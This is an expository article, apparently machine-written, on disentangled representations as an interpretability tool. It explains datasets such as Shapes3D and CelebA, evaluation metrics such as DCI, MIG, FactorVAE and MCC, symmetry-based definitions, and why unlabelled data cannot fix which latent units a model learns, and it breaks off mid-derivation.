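# Disentangled representations as an interpretability tool: what makes a latent unit interpretable

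## Latent units, factors and attributes

A disentangled representation describes a piece of data, most often an image, by a small set of separate quantities, each of which tracks one way the data vary. For a picture of a coloured block in a room, one quantity would track the block's colour, another the wall's colour, and another the camera angle. Researchers train neural networks to produce such descriptions, usually without specifying what the quantities should be. Each quantity is a *latent unit* (latent because it is not observed directly in the data), and the full set of units for an image is its *code*.

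Ordinary networks spread information about an image over hundreds or thousands of numbers, few of which mean anything on their own. If one unit encoded object colour and no other unit carried any information about it, a person could read the colour from that unit, or change the unit and know what the change did. How often trained units allow this depends on the criteria for calling a unit interpretable.

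### Factors and attributes

A *factor* is one way in which the data vary, such as object colour, size or camera angle. An *attribute* is a value of a factor, or a named range of values. For example, red and blue are attributes of object colour. Jun, Park and colleagues (2024) emphasise this distinction in *Disentangling Disentangled Representations*. They say earlier researchers working with the same kind of image generator tried to make the units independent of one another, but did not ask whether a unit faithfully reflects the attributes of its factor.

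Shapes3D, which Burgess and Kim (2018) released as *3D Shapes Dataset*, is a common test bed for disentangled representations. Each computer-generated image shows one object in a room, at 64 by 64 pixels. Six factors determine each image: floor colour (10 hues), wall colour (10 hues), object colour (10 hues), object size (8 values), object shape (4 values) and angle of view (15 values). Burgess and Kim call the angle of view "orientation", while *Spatial Broadcast Decoder* (2019) calls it "camera angle". The dataset contains every combination of these values exactly once, for a total of 480,000 images.

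Because a program drew the images from recorded values, anyone can check a unit against those values. Every combination of values occurs once, so knowing one factor doesn't help predict another. Red walls, for example, appear with cubes exactly as often as with spheres. The labels record only values, however, so readers still have to define the attributes. The label for object colour is a number giving a position on the colour wheel, and someone has to decide which of the ten hues count as red. Shape is already divided into four kinds, but size has eight steps, and any line between small and large is a convention.

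Real photographs come with no complete list of factors. The usual dataset of real photographs is CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces that Liu, Luo and colleagues presented in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014). A professional labelling company marked each photograph with forty yes-or-no labels. The catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, lists 202,599 images of 10,177 people and the forty labels, including Smiling, Eyeglasses, Young, Pointy Nose and Attractive.

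CelebA has forty labels, all called attributes, but they relate to factors in different ways. Black Hair, Blond Hair, Brown Hair and Gray Hair are four labels for one factor, hair colour. Young divides the factor age in two at an unstated point, which annotators may place differently. Eyeglasses is close to a factor with only two values. Lighting and head direction vary between photographs but have no label. Some labels are also correlated. When Liu and colleagues grouped the labels by the weights that a trained network had assigned to each, Attractive and Heavy Makeup fell into the same group. A unit that follows one will therefore tend to follow the other, a problem that Shapes3D rules out by design.

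### From image to code and back

A Shapes3D image is a grid of 64 × 64 pixels with three colour values each, or 12,288 numbers. An *encoder* is a neural network that turns those numbers into the code, which might have ten or twenty units. A *generator* produces an image from a code, and researchers usually call it a decoder when it is paired with an encoder. In the simplest arrangement, the autoencoder, the encoder compresses an image, the decoder rebuilds it, and training adjusts both networks to shrink the difference between the original and the copy. Training requires no labels. Six values determine a Shapes3D image completely, so a very small code can in principle suffice for a perfect copy, but nothing in this procedure makes the code's units line up with the six factors.

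A trained generator allows two operations. In *conditional generation*, a person chooses values for one or more units and generates an image from them. In *manipulation*, the person encodes an existing image, changes one unit and generates a new image. Three families of model support these operations but use the latent code differently.

Kingma and Welling introduced the *variational autoencoder*, or VAE, in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). Its encoder puts out a range of plausible codes for each image: for every unit, a mean and a spread. Training draws a code at random from that range, passes it to the decoder, and maximises

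$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] \;-\; D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

where *x* is the image, *z* the code, *q(z|x)* the encoder's range of codes for that image, and *p(x|z)* the probability that the decoder assigns to the image given the code. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and it penalises ranges that stray from a fixed bell curve *p(z)*, the prior. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a textbook, describes what can happen without this penalty: the encoder gives each image its own narrow and distant spot, and the space between the spots stays empty. A freshly chosen code would then probably fall where the decoder has had no training.

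A *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, trains a generator, which turns a code into an image, against a discriminator, which classifies images as real or generated (Dao and Lee, 2020, *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation*). A plain GAN has no encoder, so it offers no direct way to obtain the code of an existing photograph, and its training does not tie particular units to particular content. A variant called InfoGAN ties some of the units to content by raising their mutual information with the image, a measure of how much one can learn about those units from the image. On handwritten digits, one InfoGAN unit came to control which digit appeared, another its rotation and another its width.

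A *diffusion model* generates by removing noise. During training, the procedure mixes a clean image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

and the network has to predict the noise from the mixture. The quantity $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number *t* rises. To generate, the model starts from pure noise and takes some of it away at each step. A code can enter as an additional input, so that the network predicts the noise from the mixture and the code together. Yang, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Model with Cross Attention as an Inductive Bias for Disentanglement*, built a system of this kind, EncDiff. An encoder turns the image into units, and the diffusion network receives them through cross-attention, a mechanism that computes, for every position in the picture, how much weight each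 unit gets there. EncDiff runs the diffusion on a compressed version of the image, which the literature confusingly also calls a latent; it is a different object from the latent units.

A VAE's decoder receives only the code, whereas a diffusion network also receives the noisy image. If a VAE's code contains no information about wall colour, the decoder can at best guess it, and the reconstruction error rises. Individual units may still carry no information, since the pull toward the prior penalises every unit that does, but the decoder needs the code as a whole. In a diffusion network, when $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.99, the image enters the mixture with a weight of about 0.995 and the noise with a weight of 0.1, so the wall colour is clearly visible and the code adds almost nothing. The code supplies much that the mixture lacks only toward the noisy end, where the weights reverse.

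Jun and colleagues point out that a diffusion model can train with no code at all, and that the network may come to rely less on the encoder's output early in training, while that output is still unstable. Yang and colleagues swapped single units between two Shapes3D images and show examples in which only the wall colour, or only the shape, of the generated image changed, so their network must have been using its code.

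### Scalar and vector units

A latent unit can be a single number or a short vector that the model treats as a whole. Scalar units are easier to inspect, because one can vary the unit from its lowest to its highest value, generate an image at each step and see what changes. Most VAEs and GANs in this literature have scalar units.

Recent diffusion work tends to use vectors of 32 numbers as units, which a single slider can't control. These codes have to be reduced to fewer dimensions before they can be plotted, and Jun and colleagues reduce an object-colour unit from 32 dimensions to two. Before scoring vector units, they and Yang and colleagues apply principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the codes vary most. A plot or score therefore describes a summary of the unit, and the omitted detail may still affect the generated image.

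Vectors have an advantage over single numbers for some factors, such as hue. Hue runs in a circle, from red through green and blue back to red, so a single number cannot give every hue its own value without putting two nearly identical colours at opposite ends of the scale. Two or more numbers can give every hue its own value while keeping similar hues close together.

EncDiff uses both forms. Its encoder outputs 20 scalars, and a small network expands each one into a 32-number vector for the diffusion model. The vector holds no more information than the scalar, and it traces a curve through a 32-dimensional space as the scalar varies. Yang and colleagues compared this design with one whose encoder outputs the vectors directly. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how far each unit represents a single factor, the scalar design averaged 0.969 on Shapes3D and the direct vectors 0.900. They suggest that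 reducing each unit to one number helps to keep factors separate. This may be true, but the spread between training runs was 0.03 for one design and 0.045 for the other, and the comparison covers only one synthetic dataset.

### Why people who study models took up the idea

In their review *Representation Learning* (2012; journal version 2013), Bengio, Courville and Vincent asked what makes one representation of data better than another. They observed that an image results from the interaction of light sources, object shapes and surface materials, and that the shadow of one object on another can look like an edge that is not there. They wanted representations that separate these factors. To do this, they relied on the facts that the underlying factors tend to change independently and that only a few of them tend to change from one moment to the next.

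Bengio and colleagues also distinguished this goal from an older one, invariance. A network that recognises objects can discard information about lighting. But nobody knows in advance which information a later task will need, so they recommended separating as many factors as possible and discarding as little information as is practical. *Deep Learning of Representations*, a 2013 paper, stated the aim in a testable form: a simple function of the representation, ideally one that uses only a few of its elements, should be enough to predict each factor. The paper justified this aim by the faster learning of new tasks rather than by human understanding.

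In the review, Bengio and colleagues also proposed that examples of different categories tend to lie in separate regions with few examples between them, and that people may have named categories because of this structure. They called this idea "natural clustering". If they are right, a good unit should show gaps between its attributes wherever the world has gaps. The proposal concerns categories, such as kinds of object, so it gives no reason to expect a gap in a factor like brightness, which changes smoothly.

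Disentanglement also interests researchers in interpretability, the study of what networks have learned and why they produce their outputs. Dao and Lee class it among the self-interpretable methods, in which the designer builds part of the network to be readable, as opposed to methods that analyse a finished network from outside. They value it because a few units are easier to understand than a large network, but they caution that training does not identify what each unit does. Someone has to vary the InfoGAN unit repeatedly and look at the resulting images to learn that it selects the digit.

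Some evidence also suggested that networks form nameable units on their own. Liu and colleagues trained a network to tell people apart, without any attribute labels. For several of its internal neurons, they averaged the faces that produced high, medium and low responses. The average faces changed smoothly in ways a viewer could describe as gender or race. They show a selection of neurons and report no test with independent viewers, so the result establishes that such neurons exist but not how common they are.

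More recently the interest has become practical. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) uses EncDiff's units to search for spurious attributes, features that happen to accompany the right answer in the training data and that a classifier may pick up in its place. For that purpose a person or a program has to be able to trust what a unit stands for, and trust of this kind rests on three separate questions:

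- Does the unit carry one factor, and no other?
- Can a person tell which factor it is, and name it?
- Do the attributes of that factor occupy separate regions of the unit?

A latent unit can meet one criterion for interpretability without meeting the others. A unit that responds only to object colour may still give some red objects values that fall among those of blue objects. Another may separate faces into two clear groups by a property that has no name. A CelebA unit that everyone would call age may also vary with hair colour, since grey hair and age go together in the photographs.

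## When a unit carries exactly one factor

Testing whether a unit carries exactly one factor requires a list of the factors and the value of each one for every image. The Shapes3D dataset supplies both. Most tests compare the code with those values and return a score from 0 to 1, but they penalize different things, so the same code can score well on one test and badly on another.

### The importance matrix

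Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, defined three properties that earlier descriptions had left implicit. *Disentanglement* is the degree to which each unit captures at most one factor. *Completeness* is the degree to which a single unit captures each factor. *Informativeness* is how accurately one can predict the factors from the code.

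A code can have disentanglement, completeness or informativeness without the other two. If two units both track wall colour and nothing else, each is disentangled, but the code is incomplete because wall colour occupies two units. One unit with 80 distinguishable values could encode every combination of ten object colours and eight sizes. That code would be complete, because each factor occupies a single unit, but the unit would be entangled. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a code that mixes the factors linearly, so that every unit holds the same amount of information about every factor. A linear formula recovers all the factors perfectly, but disentanglement is zero. A code made of blurred copies of the factors, one per unit, is disentangled and complete but predicts exact values poorly.

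Eastwood and Williams measure disentanglement and completeness by training one predictor per factor from the whole code and recording how much each unit contributes to each prediction. They tried two kinds of predictor. In the lasso, a linear method that pushes small weights to zero, a unit's contribution is the size of its weight. In a random forest, a collection of decision trees, it is how often the trees split on that unit. The results form an importance matrix *R* with one row per unit and one column per factor. The matrix below uses invented values, scaled so that each column sums to 1.

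| | Object colour | Size | Camera angle | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| Unit 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Unit 3 | 0 | 0.85 | 0 | 1 |
| Unit 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Completeness | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.86 | |

The disentanglement of unit *i* depends on how evenly its row is spread over the *K* factors:

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_{k} R_{ik}}$$

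Dividing each row by its sum turns it into shares. Unit 1's shares are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. With logarithms to base 3, the large share contributes −0.086 and each small one −0.136, so the score is 1 − 0.359, or about 0.64. Unit 2's shares are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and its score is about 0.37. Units 3 and 4 each matter for only one factor, so each has one share of 1 and two of 0, which gives a score of 1. The overall score is an average weighted by row sums, so a dead unit, which doesn't help predict any factor, has no effect on it. Here the average is 0.84, and unit 2 accounts for only 7 per cent of the weight.

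Completeness is the same calculation applied to a column, with the number of units as the base of the logarithm. The column for object colour is 0.90, 0.10, 0, 0. In base 4, the two non-zero entries contribute −0.068 and −0.166, so the completeness for object colour is 1 − 0.068 − 0.166, or about 0.77. The unweighted average completeness over the three factors is 0.75.

Scores from different datasets are hard to compare because the base of the logarithm changes with the number of factors. A unit split evenly between two factors scores 0.37 if the dataset has three factors and 0.61 if it has six, as Shapes3D does. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) objects to using entropy at all. It argues that a unit should score high if it reflects one factor well and all the others equally poorly, and it constructs such a representation that scores only 0.6. The formula does give a lower score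 when the importance outside the main factor is spread evenly than when it falls on one factor. Shares of 0.90, 0.10 and 0 score 0.70, while unit 1 scores 0.64. It is hard to see why a tenth of a unit's importance should matter less to someone interpreting the unit when it all belongs to one wrong factor.

A code can also score well on disentanglement while leaving factors out. *Unsupervised Disentanglement with Tensor Product Representations on the Torus* (2022) therefore multiplies the score by the rank of *R* (the number of linearly independent rows) divided by the number of factors, which lowers the score when there are too few expressive units.

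The disentanglement score also depends on the choice of predictor. Eastwood and Williams rendered 200,000 images of a teapot with five factors: azimuth (its rotation about the vertical axis), elevation, and the amounts of red, green and blue. They trained four models with ten units each. The ordinary VAE scored 0.67 with the lasso and 0.86 with the random forest, while InfoGAN scored 0.75 and 0.91. The β-VAE, a VAE with a heavier penalty for straying from the prior, matched the ordinary VAE with the lasso and scored slightly higher with the forest. Later work settled on a third predictor, gradient-boosted trees. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) trained them on 10,000 images and tested them on 5,000, and *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) uses the same procedure.

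To address this dependence, Eastwood and colleagues added a score called explicitness, which measures how complex a predictor must be to extract the information. They plot prediction error against the predictor's capacity and compute the score from the area under the curve. On MPI3D-Real, a dataset with seven factors, a plain autoencoder with 10 units scored 0.99 for informativeness and 0.72 for explicitness, and one with 500 units scored 1.0 and 0.93. The larger code is easier for a program to use, but not for a person who has to read 500 units.

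They also worked out what perfect scores guarantee. If the code has as many units as factors, and disentanglement and completeness are both 1, the matrix pairs each unit with exactly one factor. If informativeness is also 1 and the predictor is linear, the units equal the standardised factors up to order and sign. With a nonlinear predictor, each unit may also be a stretched or bent version of its factor. That guarantee requires an importance measure that is zero only when the predictor ignores the unit. Some measures average over examples, so a unit that helps on some images and hurts on others can appear irrelevant.

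### Scores that use no importance matrix

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, wanted a score that did not depend on training a classifier. Their *mutual information gap*, or MIG, takes each factor in turn and computes its mutual information with every unit. It then subtracts the second-highest value from the highest and divides by the factor's entropy, the most information that any unit could hold about it. The score is the average over factors:

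$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{I(z_{(1)};v_k) - I(z_{(2)};v_k)}{H(v_k)}$$

Here $v_k$ is a factor, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(2)}$ are the two units with the most information about it. Object shape in Shapes3D has four equally common values, so its entropy is 2 bits. If the best unit holds 1.8 bits about shape and the second holds 0.2, the gap is $(1.8 - 0.2)/2 = 0.8$. If the second unit also holds 1.8 bits, the gap is zero. Chen and colleagues subtract the second unit's information to detect codes in which each unit blends several factors and codes in which a second unit redundantly encodes the same factor.

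MIG doesn't compare the factors within a unit, so it is closer to a measure of completeness than of disentanglement. The 80-valued unit for colour and size would get the maximum score on both factors. *FAVAE* (2019) reports that on simple data, a strong penalty during training gathered all the factors into one unit, and MIG went up. The researchers had to exclude such cases from their results.

Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, built the *FactorVAE score* on groups of images that share one factor value. The procedure has five steps:

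1. Choose a factor, fix its value, and generate images in which all the other factors vary.
2. Encode the images and divide each unit by its standard deviation over the whole dataset.
3. Find the unit that varies least within the group, and note it together with the fixed factor.
4. Repeat many times, and assign each unit to the factor with which it most often appears.
5. Count how often this assignment identifies the fixed factor correctly.

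Kim and Mnih designed the FactorVAE score to replace a score from the original β-VAE work, in which a linear classifier predicted the fixed factor from the average differences between pairs of codes. They show a β-VAE that scored 100 per cent on that earlier measure while ignoring orientation. It had units for horizontal position, vertical position and scale, so when all three varied, the classifier could identify orientation as the fixed factor by elimination. The FactorVAE score prevents this because it requires a unit that varies least specifically when orientation is fixed.

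The score records only which unit varies least, not how much it varies. Suppose that fixing object colour reduces the variance of unit 1 to 0.3 while the variance of every other unit stays near 1. Unit 1 varies least in every round, so the score is perfect, although other factors still cause 30 per cent of its variance. The score also doesn't penalise two units for carrying the same factor, since it accepts either one as correct.

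The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) comes from research on recovering hidden signals from mixtures. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) traces its use for this purpose to a 2016 paper by Hyvärinen and Morioka. *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) defines it in three steps: compute the absolute correlation between every factor and every unit, pair each factor with a different unit to maximize the total correlation, and average the correlations of the pairs. The average leaves out everything outside the chosen pairs, including whatever else a matched unit carries. A unit that is an even mixture of two independent factors still has a correlation of 0.71 with each. Ordinary correlation also measures only straight-line relations, so a unit that encodes its factor along a curve scores lower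 even if it encodes nothing else.

Because these metrics follow such different rules, they can be expected to disagree. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) compared several VAEs on Shapes3D over three training runs each. DIP-VAE-II, a variant that penalises correlations between units, came first on the two scores that ignore duplicates, disentanglement from the importance matrix (0.867) and the FactorVAE score (0.996). The β-VAE came first on the two that subtract a runner-up, MIG (only 0.169) and SAP (0.224), which measures the gap between the two units that best predict each factor. A researcher could therefore conclude that the problem was nearly solved on this dataset or far from solved, depending on whether they reported only the FactorVAE score or only MIG.

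### Forcing the other factors to change

Most of these scores summarise how units and factors vary together on average. Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, proposed a causal test: hold one factor fixed, force the others to change, and see whether the unit moves. They call the movement *post-interventional disagreement*, or PIDA. For a unit $Z_l$, a factor $G_i$ held at the value $g_i$, and other factors $G_J$ forced to the values $g_J$,

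$$\mathrm{PIDA} = d\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[Z_l \mid do(G_i \leftarrow g_i)\big],\; \mathbb{E}\big[Z_l \mid do(G_i \leftarrow g_i,\, G_J \leftarrow g_J)\big]\Big)$$

where *d* is a distance and *do* means that an experimenter sets the value from outside. For example, one sets the object's colour to red, lets everything else vary, and finds that the unit averages 0.50. One then also forces the object to its largest size, and the average becomes 0.56. The disagreement is 0.06. Suter and colleagues take the largest disagreement that any setting of the other factors produces, and average it over the values of the fixed factor. They call the result EMPIDA. Dividing it by the largest deviation of the unit when nothing is fixed, and subtracting from 1, gives their *interventional robustness score*.

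Setting a factor to a value differs from selecting images that already have that value. Suter and colleagues give the example of a robot trained on 3D-printed objects, where the printer can make certain shapes only in certain colours. If we select the red objects, the unit may change because red objects tend to have a particular shape, whereas repainting an object leaves its shape unchanged, so any change in the unit is due to colour. In Shapes3D the two procedures give the same answer because every combination of values appears once. For correlated data, Suter and colleagues derive a way to use ordinary labelled images to estimate the effect of setting a value, provided that the factors do not cause one another.

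One study tested five models with ten units each on a dataset of simple shapes. Units that scored high on mutual information usually scored high on robustness too, with some exceptions. One unit ranked in the top 18 per cent by importance and the top third by mutual information, but in the bottom 4 per cent by robustness. On average it followed the object's scale almost linearly, but a change in horizontal position, vertical position or orientation could still shift it considerably. Each of these effects was too noisy for a pairwise measure to detect, and part of the harm came from the effects adding up. Reading such a unit as "scale" would be right for most images but badly wrong for a few.

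The test uses the worst case, so one odd combination of factors can lower a unit's score considerably. Whether that is a defect depends on how much harm a misreading would do. The original version also compares only averages, so it would miss a factor that changes the spread of the unit's values but not their mean. In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) therefore allow any measure of difference between the two distributions. They define a code as disentangled if each unit has a factor that, once fixed, keeps the other factors from affecting the unit at all (an EMPIDA of zero). A unit whose value never changes also meets this definition, so the definition establishes only that a unit carries *at most* one factor. Establishing that it carries exactly one also requires informativeness.

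### Defining factors by transformations

In *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) replaced the list of factors with a set of *symmetry transformations*, changes that alter only one aspect of the world. Their example is a grid on which a single object can move horizontally, move vertically, or step around a circle of hues. Because an object that leaves one edge of the grid reappears at the opposite edge, the moves form a mathematical *group*, in which every move has an inverse and any two moves combine into another. This group splits into three subgroups, one for each kind of change.

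A code is disentangled with respect to such a split if it divides into parts, called subspaces, so that each subgroup changes one part and leaves the others untouched. With *N* positions in each direction and *N* hues, Higgins and colleagues construct a code that gives each factor a circle of its own:

$$\text{code} = \big(u(x),\, u(y),\, u(c)\big), \qquad u(k) = \Big(\cos\tfrac{360^\circ k}{N},\ \sin\tfrac{360^\circ k}{N}\Big)$$

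Here *x* and *y* are the object's horizontal and vertical positions, *c* is its hue, and *u* maps each of them to the two coordinates of a point on a circle. One step in hue rotates the hue point by 1/*N* of a turn and leaves the two position points where they are. With ten hues, each step is a turn of 36 degrees.

The code therefore has six numbers for three factors, which would be a fault by the completeness score. It is not a fault under the symmetry-based definition, which restricts which changes may affect a part but not how many numbers the part contains or which axes describe it. This definition also allows vector units, such as the 32-number vectors in recent diffusion models, as long as each vector is treated as a whole. Higgins and colleagues also define a stricter, linear version, in which each transformation multiplies its part by a matrix, as the rotation does here. *Quantifying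 and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020) gave researchers a way to measure the linear version and train for it.

The definition suits some factors better than others. Hue and rotation have natural groups, but object size in Shapes3D has a smallest and a largest value, and a step beyond either has no meaning unless the scale wraps around artificially, as the grid does. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that they offer a definition but no general method for learning such codes.

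### Four hard cases

When two units copy the same factor, each passes the disentanglement score and the causal test, because only that factor moves it. The FactorVAE score is unaffected, and MCC uses one copy and ignores the other. Under the symmetry-based definition, the copies form one two-unit part. MIG for the factor drops to zero, and completeness drops to 0.70 in a ten-unit code where the two copies share importance equally. The drop in completeness depends on the predictor. The lasso can put all its weight on one copy, which makes the other look dead and keeps completeness at 1.

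A looser kind of duplication is common outside image models. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a language model's activations as many features, only a few of which are active at once. They generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject domain. Most features responded to a single concept, so disentanglement was high, but completeness was low, since a predictor generally needed about ten features before its accuracy on a concept stopped improving. Each feature may still be readable on its own, but someone who inspects only one of the ten will miss other places where the model represents the concept.

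*The factors are correlated in the data.* Correlation distorts the scores, and in opposite directions. Take two factors with two equally common values each, which agree in 90 per cent of images, and a perfect code with one unit for each. Each unit now holds 0.53 bits of information about the other factor, out of a possible 1 bit, so MIG falls to 0.47. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) shows that MCC can rise instead. It analyses a code for three factors in which one unit is correct and the other two are mixtures of the two remaining factors. When the mixtures are even, the score is

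$$\mathrm{MCC}(\rho) = \frac{1}{3}\left(1 + 2\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}\right)$$

where ρ is the correlation between the two mixed factors. This gives 0.80 when they are independent and 0.97 when their correlation is 0.8. The mixing is the same in both cases. An MCC above 0.9 on correlated data is therefore weak evidence that anything has been separated, and even the 0.80 is generous for a code in which two units out of three are useless for telling their factors apart.

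The causal definition is better suited to correlated factors. Suter and colleagues require only that changing one factor from outside leaves the others unchanged, and Marconato and colleagues point out that factors can meet this condition and still be correlated through a common cause. For example, colour and shape remain separate factors even if a printer causes them to be correlated.

Many training methods push the units toward independence, which conflicts with the data when the factors themselves are correlated. In *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning*, Łazęcka and Szczurek (2026) prove that, for linear transformations of a code, restricting the units' correlations in this case limits how strongly each unit can correlate with its own factor. For two factors with a correlation of 0.8, and a code that contains both exactly, their formulas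 give a correlation of 1 between each unit and its factor if the units may be correlated with each other. This falls to 0.89 if the units must be uncorrelated, and to 0.60 if each unit may correlate only with its own factor. The strictest reading of "this factor and no other" therefore produces the units that follow their factors least closely. It also treats any correlation with another factor as a flaw, although an accurate colour unit should correlate with shape whenever colour and shape are correlated in the data.

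*The factor wraps around.* A teapot's azimuth runs in a circle, as hue does, so a single number represents it poorly. In Eastwood and Williams's experiment, several units resembled the sine or cosine of the azimuth. InfoGAN used three units for it, and the other models used more. The best code has one unit for the sine and one for the cosine, but it gets the same completeness score as a redundant copy, 0.70, even though both units are needed. MCC does no better, because over a full turn an angle measured from 0 to 360 degrees has a correlation of 0.78 with its sine (ignoring the sign) and zero with its cosine. Treating the pair as a single vector unit, as the symmetry-based definition permits, removes the difficulty.

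Rotation in three dimensions is even harder to divide into factors, because turning an object by 90 degrees about one axis and then another gives a different result from making the same turns in the reverse order. The group of such rotations therefore does not split into one subgroup per axis, and Higgins and colleagues conclude that all three angles must share a single part of the code. Even if a benchmark lists the angles as three factors, no representation can separate them in the way this definition requires.

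*A factor can be divided in several ways.* Shapes3D lists object colour as one factor, hue. A code might represent hue with two units, one running from red to green and the other from blue to yellow. Judged by the Shapes3D list, both units are disentangled but the code is incomplete. If the list instead had red–green and blue–yellow as two factors, the same code would be disentangled and complete, and a code with a single unit for hue would be entangled. Eastwood and Williams treated the red, green and blue of their teapots as three factors, so a model that learned hue and brightness would have scored lower in their experiment.

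Higgins and colleagues accept that whether a code is disentangled depends on how the group is divided. The colour part of a code may use red, green and blue axes or a hue axis. A code with a single part for position is entangled if horizontal and vertical movement count separately, and disentangled if position counts as a whole. They assume that the structure of the world favours some "natural" division, which an agent might discover by acting on things and seeing what stays the same. However, an impossibility theorem they cite rules out finding that division from unlabelled data without some built-in bias. Eastwood and Williams point out that if the data depend on a linear combination of factors whose joint distribution looks the same from every direction, one can recover the factors only up to an arbitrary rotation, even with perfect knowledge of the data. Disentanglement and completeness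 then depend on which rotation the model happens to learn, and only informativeness remains meaningful.

### Data without known factors

Every score described so far needs labelled factors, which most real data lack. One substitute is to train the same model twice from different random initializations and compute MCC between the two codes, as *Sparse Shift Autoencoders* describes. A high value shows that both runs learned the same units, but not that each unit carries a single factor, because two runs can learn the same mixture of factors.

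Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, offer a fuller evaluation procedure. Their model, bfVAE, combines the β-VAE's penalty on the total information in the code, Kim and Mnih's penalty on dependence between units, and an adjustable target for how much information the code should carry. The evaluation also works for other VAEs. It relates the units to the observed features (the pixels of an image or the columns of a table) rather than to the unknown factors.

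The first tool, FVH-LT, encodes each example, moves one unit through a range of values while holding the others fixed, decodes the results, and measures how much each feature varies. This yields a matrix with a row for each unit and a column for each feature. The second, DBSR-LS, analyzes the encoder by fitting a sparse linear regression of the units on the features. It separates associations specific to one unit from those that several units share. The numbering of units is arbitrary, so the first unit in one run may correspond to the third in another. Lang and colleagues therefore train each model several times, usually ten, discard the units that carry almost no information, and match the remaining ones by the similarity of their rows before averaging.

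They condense the resulting matrix *A* into a *latent space separation index*:

$$\mathrm{LSSI} = c_1 c_2\,\frac{\sum_{k<j}\big\lVert\,|A_k|-|A_j|\,\big\rVert_1}{\sum_{k<j}\big(\lVert A_k\rVert_1+\lVert A_j\rVert_1\big)}$$

The fraction is higher when the rows of different units overlap less. If one unit affects only the first two of four features and another only the last two, with equal strength, the fraction is 1. If the first unit affects features one to three and the second features two to four, it falls to a third. The multiplier $c_1$ lowers the index when the units leave many features unexplained, and $c_2$ lowers it when one or two units account for nearly all the effect on the features.

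Lang and colleagues tried the method on seven datasets, including wine measurements, football statistics, gene activity in tumours and CelebA. On the two datasets with known factors, both simulated tables, the index ranked models much as the β-VAE and FactorVAE scores did. This agreement may not hold for images, because a unit for object colour and a unit for object shape change many of the same pixels. A perfectly disentangled code for Shapes3D could therefore have heavily overlapping rows, while units for wall colour and floor colour would look well separated. Lang and colleagues call the index a non-causal proxy. It suits tables in which different factors show up in different columns, and it gives researchers a measure they previously lacked for such data.

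## Why data alone do not determine the units

Most methods train only on images, without any list of factors. Many different codes then fit the images equally well, and most of those codes mix the factors.

### Rotating two factors

Suppose that two factors, object size *s* and brightness *b*, vary independently, and that each follows a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1). A generator *G* draws an image from each pair of values. Now turn the axes through 45 degrees to define two new units:

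$$u_1 = \frac{s+b}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{b-s}{\sqrt2}$$

A two-dimensional bell curve with the same spread in every direction looks the same after a rotation, so $u_1$ and $u_2$ are again independent and again follow standard bell curves. A second generator can undo the rotation first and then apply *G*:

$$G'(u_1,u_2)=G\!\left(\frac{u_1-u_2}{\sqrt2},\ \frac{u_1+u_2}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

*G'* produces the same images as *G*, with the same frequencies. But raising $u_1$ by 1 makes the object larger and brighter, by 0.71 each, and raising $u_2$ by 1 makes it smaller and brighter, so neither unit alone is enough to determine the object's size.

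Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, give a similar example for faces. They start with three units, one each for face direction, skin brightness and hair length, and rotate the three. The first new unit is 0.75 times direction plus 0.25 times brightness plus 0.61 times hair length. The new code can reconstruct every face just as well as the old one, but its units are no longer interpretable.

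### The general theorem

Real factors need not follow bell curves, and rotating other distributions usually leaves a trace. Two factors spread evenly between 0 and 1 fill a square. Rotation turns the square into a diamond, and the new units are no longer independent. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that an undetectable mixture exists all the same, for any two or more independent factors with continuous distributions. They construct it in four steps:

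1. Replace each factor's value by its percentile, the share of the data with a lower value. Every factor is now spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile by the corresponding value of a standard bell curve.
3. Rotate, using a matrix *A* that has no zero entries, so that every new unit depends on every factor.
4. Undo step 2, then step 1.

If *g* stands for the first step and *h* for the second, the whole transformation is

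$$f(\mathbf{z}) = g^{-1}\big(h^{-1}(A\,h(g(\mathbf{z})))\big)$$

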